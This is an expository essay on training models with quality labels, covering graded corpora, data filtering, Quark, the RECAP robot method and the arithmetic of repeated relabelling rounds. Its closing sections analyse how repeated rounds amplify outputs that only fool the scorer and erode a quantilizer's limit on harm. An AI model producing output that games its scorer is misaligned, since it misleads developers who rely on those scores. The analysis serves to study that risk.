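Starting from the 12-trillion-token model, training with grades improved scores on all four tests. Starting from the 18-trillion-token model, it improved only the HumanEval score. Math scores fell with or without grades, but they fell less with grades. On GSM8K, the graded model finished 4.6 points below the starting point and 9.2 points above the ungraded model. On MATH, it finished 8 points below the starting point and 3.5 points above the ungraded model.

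A plausible reason is that the model had come to write better mathematics than the corpus contained. A label can make the model write more like the best documents in the data, which doesn't help if the model already writes better ones. The grades then mostly limit the damage from further training. The exception is HumanEval, where the score rose 11 points above its starting value. This is the best evidence that grades can still improve a strong model.

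### The cost of grading

Training on the graded mathematics and programming corpora took up to 2.8 times less computation than standard training to reach the same scores, even counting the computation used by the judge. In these runs, the 7.5-billion-parameter model went through a fixed corpus as many as 16 times. On HumanEval, standard training levelled off below the score that graded training reached, which Cui and colleagues describe as breaking through a ceiling. That ceiling applies only to the corpus they used, and fresh text might also raise it.

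On the Dolmino mixture, standard training needed 1.8 to 3.1 times as much computation to match the code performance of the model trained with quality grades, and it never caught up in mathematics. The gap in mathematics shrank from 13.5 points after a quarter of the data to 10.7 at the end.

The compute needed for grading depends on which of the judge's parameters are counted. Under the paper's formula, training a 7.5-billion-parameter model takes 45 billion operations per token. Grading takes 60 billion per token if all 30 billion of the judge's parameters count, and about 6 billion if only the active ones do. Grading the Crane corpora would then take about 21% or 2% as much compute as the whole training run, excluding the compute for the text the judge writes. Cui and colleagues call the compute for grading a small fraction of training, which fits the lower figure better, but they don't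 say which count they used. With the higher count, grading all of Dolmino would take more compute than training on it once.

### Good code by the wrong standard

For code, "high" was a poor choice of label because the rubric describes good teaching text and doesn't cover whether a program works. Only about 3.5% of documents in Swallow Code got the top grade, so by Bayes' rule the label could raise a program's probability by a factor of up to 29, or 4.8 bits. With this label, the HumanEval score was 36.0, about the same as the baseline's. Cui and colleagues say the top documents tend to be templated code in a narrow range of styles, and that the judge probably treated conventional code as good code.

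The label's effect is clearest on MBPP. The original test gives the model a task and an example call, such as one to a function named find_Volume, then runs the model's program under that name. With the "high" quality prefix, the model preferred names like calculate_triangular_prism_volume. It used the wrong function name in 58% of its programs, and its score fell to 21.8, from 49.6 without a prefix. Most of those programs failed only because of the name. When the name was right, 53.9% of its programs passed, slightly more than the 50.3% without the prefix.

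Cui and colleagues then changed the test so that the prompt includes the function's first line, and the score with "high" rose to 59.4. They used the revised test for every other MBPP result. This is reasonable, since the failures were weak evidence about programming ability. But for a user who needs a particular function name, a longer, more descriptive name is an error, as it was in the original test.

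Programs written with the "high" prefix also tried more often to load libraries that the test environment lacked. On MBPP, 11.7% of programs with this prefix failed this way, compared with 5.8% of programs without a prefix.

Agreement among judges would not reveal a mismatch of this kind. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) reports that four judge models and six human experts ranked four versions of a corpus by quality in the same order. Yet a system that looked up answers in the corpus was no more accurate with the higher-ranked versions.

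### Fewer errors or more excellent answers

Benchmark averages like these can't show whether a label makes rare, excellent outputs common. If a model already solves a fraction s of the problems, even a perfect label can raise its success rate by a factor of at most 1/s, or log₂(1/s) bits. In the run from scratch, the GSM8K score rose from 35.8% to 50.2%, a gain of about 0.5 bits out of a possible 1.5. Raising the probability of a one-in-ten-thousand output to 1 takes 13.3 bits, more than any of the eight tests can measure.

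The paper's breakdown of failed programs suggests that the gains came largely from fewer careless mistakes. It sorts the outputs of the model trained on Swallow Code by type of error, using the best checkpoint for each setting.

| HumanEval programs | No prefix | "medium-low" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 37.5% | 44.8% |
| Ran but gave a wrong answer | 42.7% | 45.2% |
| Crashed on an undefined name | 14.7% | 3.1% |

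The label nearly eliminated crashes from undefined names, while wrong answers became slightly more common. If the programs that no longer crashed had passed about 44% of the time, as the model's other programs did without a prefix, that alone would have raised the pass rate from 37.5% to 42.6%, which is 70% of the gain. The same calculation accounts for about half of the gain on MBPP. The remaining few percentage points could reflect better programming.

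The scores for the five grades on Dolmino support the same conclusion. Going from "low" to "medium-low" raised the average by 3.8 points, the next two steps added 1.8 and 0.9, and the step to "high" lowered it by 1.4. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the worst documents.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, reached a similar conclusion about filters. Many developers choose pretraining text with a classifier that has learned to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document x the score

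s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

where p_HQ(x) is the document's probability in the trusted collection and p_LQ(x) its probability in the web text. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. A document can therefore score highly because it resembles the trusted collection or because it is unlike the mass of web pages, and the filter can't tell these apart.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top fractions of a web corpus. Accuracy on a school science test generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the filter were finding text like the trusted collection, the models should also have become better at predicting that collection. With most collections they improved only up to a point, and with two of them the strictest filters made prediction worse than no filter. The researchers conclude that filters are mainly useful for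 removing bad text at scale, and that using one to select a tiny subset of the best text is a mistake.

Very strict filtering can still raise accuracy, so their results don't imply that a mild filter is enough. In another experiment, they treated the best 20% of the web corpus as a trusted collection large enough to train on without repeats, which gave an accuracy of 50.1%. When they trained a new classifier on that collection and kept only the top 1% of the web text, accuracy rose to 53.8%. However, such a classifier selects text unlike the junk, and a label based on it would mark the same kind of text.

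Cui and colleagues used a judge model instead of a classifier of this kind, and the judge could in principle recognise excellence itself. Their grades still behaved much as one would expect from this study.

### Keeping the low grades

To see whether low-graded text is worth keeping, Cui and colleagues trained models on only the top grade of Crane Math, the top two grades, and the top three, with the grades attached each time. The wider selections did better, and the gap grew with more training. The model trained on only the top grade began to get worse beyond about 10²¹ operations, probably because it had repeated its small corpus too many times.

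They take this as support for labelling over filtering. But even the widest selection left out the two lowest grades, so the experiment doesn't show that the worst documents help. All three selections also had labels, so the experiment compares more labelled data with less. It doesn't include the plain filtered corpus that a developer would normally use.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested the effect of removing the worst documents. It compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models of 330 million parameters or more eventually predicted held-out text best after training on the unfiltered sample. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models after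 enough training, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

These results come from a corpus so small that the models had to read it many times. For a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that dropping the filter may start to help at about 10³⁰ operations. Training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on Dolmino took about 5 × 10²¹, roughly 200 million times less. With ordinary amounts of compute, filtering will still work better when there is more good text than a model can get through. Mohri and colleagues didn't test labels, but their results suggest that labels are most useful where good text is scarce and the model would otherwise have to repeat it, as with mathematics and code.

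### Grades in finetuning

Grades helped less in finetuning than in pretraining. Cui and colleagues finetuned the Dolmino models on three sets of example conversations, with the grade in the system message, the hidden instruction that precedes a conversation. Grades raised the average over twelve tests from 36.5 to 37.7 on a general set, from 49.2 to 50.0 on a set of reasoning examples, and from 43.7 to 45.4 on a set of long examples. On the reasoning set, the coding average fell by 0.9. Developers usually filter finetuning data heavily, so the examples differ less in quality and a label has less to mark.

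When nearly every document deserves a 4, a score from 1 to 5 carries little information. For the long examples, the researchers therefore had the judge compare documents in pairs, with each document taking part in seven comparisons. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every document i a strength γᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = exp(γᵢ) / (exp(γᵢ) + exp(γⱼ))

Cui and colleagues then split the ranking into five grades, with the top 15% marked "high". The average rose from 45.4 to 46.1. They credit the better calibration, but the judge's instructions had also changed, so the gain could come from either change. In the pairwise version, the judge was told to check whether the final answer was correct and to value hard problems over easy ones. The original rubric didn't cover difficulty.

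D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Treasure Hunt*, added labels at the same stage at Cohere, an AI company. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.7 million examples in 23 languages and attached "training-time markers" for quality, length, subject, task, format and language. The markers appear after the user's request and again before the reply. In half of the examples, they removed all the markers from the request, so the model had to work them out and write them before it answered.

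The user then doesn't have to supply a prefix, which is the main inconvenience of Introspective Training. With markers that the model inferred itself, its replies beat those of Google's Gemma2-9B 37.8% of the time, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 32.1% for a model finetuned on the same data without markers. The gain rose to 9.1 points in subjects such as law and medicine that each made up less than 5% of the training data. Dropping the markers from some training requests was essential. The model guessed the subject correctly 74.9% of the time when half of the training requests had no markers, but only 3.3% of the time when all of them had some.

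The markers worked best for properties that software can measure exactly. When asked to stay under a word limit, the unmarked model exceeded it 36.6% of the time. Writing the limit as a length marker reduced violations to 1.25%. The marker's limit is in tokens, not words, which makes it somewhat stricter because a text usually has more tokens than words.

Quality changed much less. D'souza and colleagues scored the training examples mostly by human ratings or with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a reply, and marked each example with its quartile. They varied the quality markers at test time and had the same reward model compare the replies with the unmarked model's. The win rate ranged from 48.2% to 56.5%. If the markers controlled quality exactly and the quartiles ranked replies to the same request, a top-quartile reply would beat a random one 87.5% of the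 time, and a bottom-quartile reply would do so 12.5% of the time.

The quarters divide all examples in a language, however, so some of the difference between them must reflect which requests tend to get high-scoring replies. To the extent that a marker reflects the type of request, it can do little to improve the reply to a given one. The network may also have learned the distinction poorly, since a text's quality score is harder to infer than its length. The evaluation should have made the markers look more effective than they were, because the same reward model labeled the data and graded the replies.

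## Labelling the model's own outputs and training again

In the cases so far, the labels were applied to a fixed collection of text, images or recorded attempts, so the cap of 1/p(c) held once. In a relabelling round, the developer labels the model's own samples and trains the model on them. Good outputs then become more common in the model's base distribution, and the next round starts from that distribution.

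Let p₀ be the original base distribution, and p₁ the distribution that the model produces under the label after one exact round. Bayes' rule gives p₁(x) ≤ p₀(x)/p₀(c), and the same rule applied to p₁ gives p₂(x) ≤ p₁(x)/p₁(c). After n rounds the caps have multiplied:

pₙ(x) ≤ p₀(x) / (p₀(c) · p₁(c) · … · pₙ₋₁(c))

Four rounds with a top-tenth label can multiply an output's probability by up to 10,000, enough in principle to make a one-in-ten-thousand output the usual one. This only works if each round takes the top tenth of the newest samples. A test suite always gives the same result for the same program, so after one exact round every output passes, p₁(c) is 1, and further rounds change nothing. To keep improving the model, the developer has to raise the standard or use a scorer whose mistakes vary from one judgment to the next.

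### Quark: sorting samples into fifths

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, raised the standard automatically by ranking the samples against one another. They started from the large version of GPT-2 and repeated three steps:

1. The model continues a set of training prompts, a scorer rates each continuation, and the software adds it to a pool that also holds all earlier samples.
2. The software sorts the pool by score and cuts it into equal groups, five in the toxicity experiments. Each group has its own control token.
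3. The model trains on samples from every group, with the group's token in front.

From the second round on, the model samples with the top group's token, so each new batch comes from the best behaviour it has learned so far. The pool always has a top fifth, however good it becomes, and conditioning on that fifth can make an output up to 5 times as likely in each round. Over six rounds the limit would be about 15,600 times if each round used only fresh samples, but the pool also contains old samples, which slow the gain.

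The training objective for a continuation y of prompt x with token r is

log p(y | x, r) − β · Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the original model. At each token of the continuation, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities, p₀, and the current model's, p. The constant β was 0.05.

Lu and colleagues used Google's Perspective API to score toxicity. They trained on 85,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text, then tested on 10,000 other, non-toxic prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. They compared Quark with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

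| | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, on story-writing prompts | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 (lower is more fluent) | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

If all prompts were alike and continuations independent, the first two figures in the second row would mean that PPO cut toxic continuations from about 2.9% to 0.2%, and Quark would cut them to 0.14%. As in the 2023 pretraining experiments, training only has to remove a small share of bad outputs, which takes very little selection. The same scorer labelled the training data and measured the results. People judged Quark's continuations less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. Against PPO, both figures were 12%, so the human judgments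 did not show the small lead that Quark has in the table. They did show a lead on the story prompts, where people judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 15% of pairs and more toxic in 8%.

In a second test, Quark continued prompts with negative sentiment positively 47% of the time. Keskar and colleagues' CTRL, steered by control codes that mark a text's source, did so 19% of the time, and GPT-2 never did.

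The best evidence that repetition matters is an experiment in which Lu and colleagues drew every batch of samples from the original GPT-2 instead of the improving model. With the rest of the method unchanged, 18.3% of validation prompts produced a toxic continuation, against 3.5% for the full method. They also tried training on the top group alone, which amounts to filtering, instead of keeping the poor samples under their own tokens. That cut the figure to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few sequences in the top group.

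These are results for a small model from 2019, and their interest now is mostly historical.

### A robot that learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used the same loop on physical tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two robot arms. The training method, RECAP, puts the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before each short sequence of movements. At deployment, the model always receives the positive label.

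The label records whether the movement went better than expected. To compute it, Amin and colleagues first train a second network, the value function, to estimate how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Each step costs 1 point, a success ends with no further cost, and a failure costs a large fixed amount. The value V of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a movement is

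(rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 600 more steps. If it predicts 500 more after the next 50 steps, the robot has saved 50 steps, and the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50. If the robot instead crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 700, the advantage is −150. Amin and colleagues label a movement "positive" when its advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task. They chose the thresholds so that about 30% of the human demonstrations qualified during pretraining and about 40% of the robot's own attempts qualified in each later round. These shares allow factors of up to 3.3 and 2.5 per movement, which can compound over the many movements in a long task.

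Subtracting V(now) solves a problem seen with code and quality grades, where the label often went to easy requests instead of good answers. A movement gets no credit just for happening when the shirt is almost folded. A good movement during a failed attempt can still earn the label, so the model can learn from parts of attempts, which a single return for the whole attempt doesn't allow.

Amin and colleagues pretrain the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then finetune it on demonstrations of one task, with every label fixed at "positive". In each round that follows, the robot attempts the task, people record whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. All corrections count as "positive", whatever the value function estimates. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), compares learning from demonstrations, corrections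 and the robot's own attempts to being taught, being coached and practising alone. Each round uses all the data collected for the task so far but restarts the model and the value function from their pretrained versions, which the team found helped limit drift.

The rounds more than doubled the number of successful espressos and folded garments of mixed kinds per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate on these two tasks. Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the mixed laundry. Two results used no human corrections in the rounds:

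- For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number folded per hour by about 50%. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly added speed.
- In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

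Assembling cardboard boxes went less smoothly. Each round had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections. Output per hour fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues also trained on the same data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, one of the weighting methods from the 2023 pretraining experiments. Both fell far short of RECAP and struggled to improve on the model trained only on demonstrations. In the conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) added a comparison in which training on demonstrations and corrections alone, without the robot's own attempts, did worse. They report an average of about 200 GPU-hours per round and acknowledge that they have not systematically studied the choice of threshold or the rule for labelling corrections.

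The robot results are the strongest evidence here that relabelling works outside simulation, but they come from tasks that the starting model could often do. Raising a success rate from 80% to 90%, for example, multiplies it by only 1.125. Amin and colleagues rely on chance variation in the robot's movements and on human corrections to find new solutions, so a solution that neither produces is never labelled. Later work studies exploration, including *ExToken* (2026), a paper on finetuning robot models that presents RECAP as background.

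### What imitating successes optimises

Decision Transformer, training on correct answers, and a round of RECAP all train a model to act as it would have acted in the attempts that went well. Russo worked out what such a step achieves when the model learns it exactly. Suppose Q(a) is the chance of success after action a, and V is the average chance of success in the same situation under the old behaviour π₀. The new behaviour π₊ is then Bayes' rule once more:

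π₊(a) = π₀(a) · Q(a) / V

An action that succeeds 20% more often than average becomes 20% more common.

Russo proves that this update is the exact solution of a trust-region problem. A trust-region method looks for the largest improvement available without moving too far from the old behaviour, because estimates based on old data become unreliable further away. Here the distance is the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each action's probability, divides by the old probability, and adds the results up:

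χ² = Σ (π₊(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a)

Because of the division by the old probability, the same increase in an action's probability adds more to the distance if the action was rare. The limit on this distance equals the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates, which Russo calls action-influence, averaged over the situations that successful attempts pass through. The user doesn't choose this limit.

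The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a fixed amount of squared change, the improvement is largest when each action's relative change is proportional to its relative advantage, (Q(a) − V)/V. Russo's formula makes the relative change equal to the relative advantage, so no other change of the same size gives a larger improvement.

In every situation, therefore, the relative improvement from the new choice of action equals both the size of the change in behaviour and the action-influence. This is easy to check with the two slot-machine arms from the first section, whose success rates are 0.495 and 0.505.

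| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | (0.50005 − 0.5) / 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Change in behaviour | 0.005²/0.5 + 0.005²/0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Action-influence | (0.005 / 0.5)² | 0.0001 |

One round therefore closes only 1% of the gap between picking at random and always pulling the better arm.

Measuring how much a new model has improved normally takes fresh samples and fresh scores. Russo's equality lets a developer estimate the improvement from the probabilities that the old and new models assign to successful attempts the developer has already labelled. If those probabilities barely differ, the round of training achieved almost nothing. When a task takes several steps, the estimate covers only a first-order approximation of the improvement, which ignores that the new model's behaviour leads to different situations. The true success rate from any situation rises,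 as a proportion of its old value, by at least the action-influence in that situation.

An exact step may not raise the success rate that the label measures, but it cannot lower it. This guarantee doesn't cover goals that the label leaves out.

### Raising the threshold for success

When success rates are close together, a stricter definition of success can spread them out. For example, a player might take each of two actions half the time. The steady action always gives a reward of 0.6. The volatile one gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 0.5. The player's average reward is 0.55.

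Labels stay faithful to the reward if each attempt is marked with a probability equal to its reward. Russo uses this method to extend his theorem to rewards that aren't simply pass or fail. The table compares it with two thresholds.

| An attempt gets the label | Steady action after conditioning | Average reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| with probability equal to its reward | 54.5% | 0.5545 | +0.0045 |
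| if it paid more than 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.5667 | +0.0167 |
| if it paid more than 0.9 | 0% | 0.5 | −0.05 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives 3.7 times the gain of the faithful label, because the steady action always passes and the volatile one passes half the time. At 0.9, only lucky volatile attempts pass, and the player does worse than before.

Russo's formula separates the two effects. The gain from a threshold, divided by the gain from the faithful label, equals

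(variation in pass rates / variation in average rewards) × correlation

Variation here means the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the correlation is between each action's quality as measured by the true reward and as measured by the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the first factor is 3.7 and the correlation is 1. At 0.9, the first factor is 11 but the correlation is −1, so the step is eleven times as large and goes in the wrong direction. With many actions, the correlation usually falls gradually as the threshold rises, which is why the gain in Russo's simulation of a hundred arms first grew with the threshold and then turned negative.

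Amin and colleagues used a stricter threshold on their T-shirt task, marking only about 10% of the data "positive". Training on good demonstrations had produced a robot that folded reliably but slowly. The stricter label favored faster movements, which suited the goal of folding more shirts per hour.

A fixed scorer of text doesn't reward luck in this way, but it can still overrate an output. An overrated text can pass with lower real quality, so raising the threshold can increase the share of passing texts that were accepted because of the scorer's mistakes.

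### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

In a problem with a single choice, Russo's update has a simple form when a developer repeats it with fresh samples. Each round multiplies every action's probability by its success rate and then rescales. The rescaling cancels when one compares two actions, so after n rounds

odds of a against b = (original odds) × (Q(a) / Q(b))ⁿ

For the two slot-machine arms, the ratio is 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. The better arm's share rises from 50% to 50.5% after one round, 55% after ten, 88% after a hundred and 99% after about 230.

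Those figures assume unlimited samples. With 1,000 pulls per round there are about 500 successes, and chance alone moves each arm's share of them by about 2.2 percentage points, while the improvement at the start is only half a point. Random drift can therefore outweigh the improvement for many rounds, and if it removes the better arm, no later round brings it back. Russo notes that the method has no built-in exploration and leaves open whether repeated rounds converge on the best behaviour.

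Rounds of labelling and training are far more effective on a rare output that scores clearly higher than the others. Suppose one output in 10,000 is excellent and always passes, while any other output passes 5% of the time, and the scorer makes its mistakes on different outputs each time it judges them. The excellent output is then 20 times as likely to pass as any other.

| Rounds completed | Excellent share of outputs | All outputs that pass |
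|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 44% | 47% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |

The first round makes excellent outputs 20 times as common but barely changes the overall pass rate. That rate is 8.7% after two rounds and 47% after three, so a developer watching only the average might conclude after the second round that the method had stalled.

This works only if the first pool of samples contains the excellent output. A pool of 10,000 holds one on average and has a 37% chance of holding none. A pool of 100,000 would hold about ten, along with roughly 5,000 ordinary outputs that passed by mistake. The network has to learn what sets those ten apart, or generalise from milder versions of the same quality. Later rounds are easier because there are more excellent examples to learn from.

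Guidance samples in proportion to p(x) · p(c|x)¹⁺ʷ, and n exact rounds of relabelling and retraining sample in proportion to p(x) · p(c|x)ⁿ. Guidance with a strength of w = 3 therefore corresponds to four rounds, without any new training. But guidance relies on the network's estimate of p(c|x) from the original samples, and magnifies any error in it. Relabelling draws new samples and scores them, so it can correct such errors. Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance could push the robot towards the edge of the movements it had learned and make it overly aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold.

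Russo shows that if the developer collects new samples after every training step, relabelling is the same as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, except for the step size. Training for longer on each batch requires fewer samples, which matters when a robot has to fold a shirt to produce each one.

### Errors compound too

Repeated rounds also make outputs that merely fool the scorer more common. Suppose the model in the last example also produces, once in 100,000 tries, a kind of output that looks excellent to the scorer but isn't. These outputs always pass, so each round multiplies their odds against ordinary outputs by 20, just as it does for excellent ones. After four rounds, 86% of outputs are excellent, nearly 9% only look excellent to the scorer, and 5% are ordinary.

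More rounds remove the ordinary outputs but don't change the ratio of excellent outputs to fakes, because both always pass. Excellent outputs began ten times as common as fakes and remain so. If fakes had started out ten times as common as excellent outputs, about 90% of the outputs after four rounds would be fakes, even though the measured pass rate would be above 99%.

The ratio of fakes to excellent outputs rises if the scorer passes fakes slightly more often. If it passes 95% of excellent outputs and 100% of fakes, the ratio grows by about 5% each round, reaching 1.2 times its starting value after four rounds and 13 times after fifty. A few rounds can therefore improve a model that many rounds would make worse.

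Repetition weakens the quantilizer's limit on harm in the same way, because each round can multiply an output's probability by up to 1/p(c). The label shares in the four rounds of the table are 5.0%, 5.2%, 8.7% and 47%, so the caps are about 20, 19, 11.5 and 2.1, and their product is about 9,400. A harmful output that always passes and occurs once in a million tries could reach one in 50,000 after the first round and about one in 106 after the fourth. The total increase has no fixed limit unless the developer also sets the number of rounds and a minimum label share.

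Quark's penalty restrains this growth because it measures the distance from the original model in every round. However, the direction in which it measures that distance leaves room for new behaviour. Suppose training raises one token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half. The divergence is then only about one bit, because every other token keeps about half its probability. With the two models exchanged in the formula, it would be about 5.6 bits. Quark's version mainly preserves what the original model often wrote, such as fluent and varied text, and adds little penalty when something rare becomes common. Lu and colleagues warn that their models inherit the biases of the toxicity scorer.

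Changing the scorer between rounds helps more if the scorers make different mistakes, but it gives no protection if they have learned the same preferences. Suppose a second judge scores two of the four rounds, and passes every excellent output but only 5% of the fakes, the same rate as for ordinary outputs. The fakes then become more common relative to ordinary outputs in only two rounds, and end at about one output in 4,250 instead of one in twelve.
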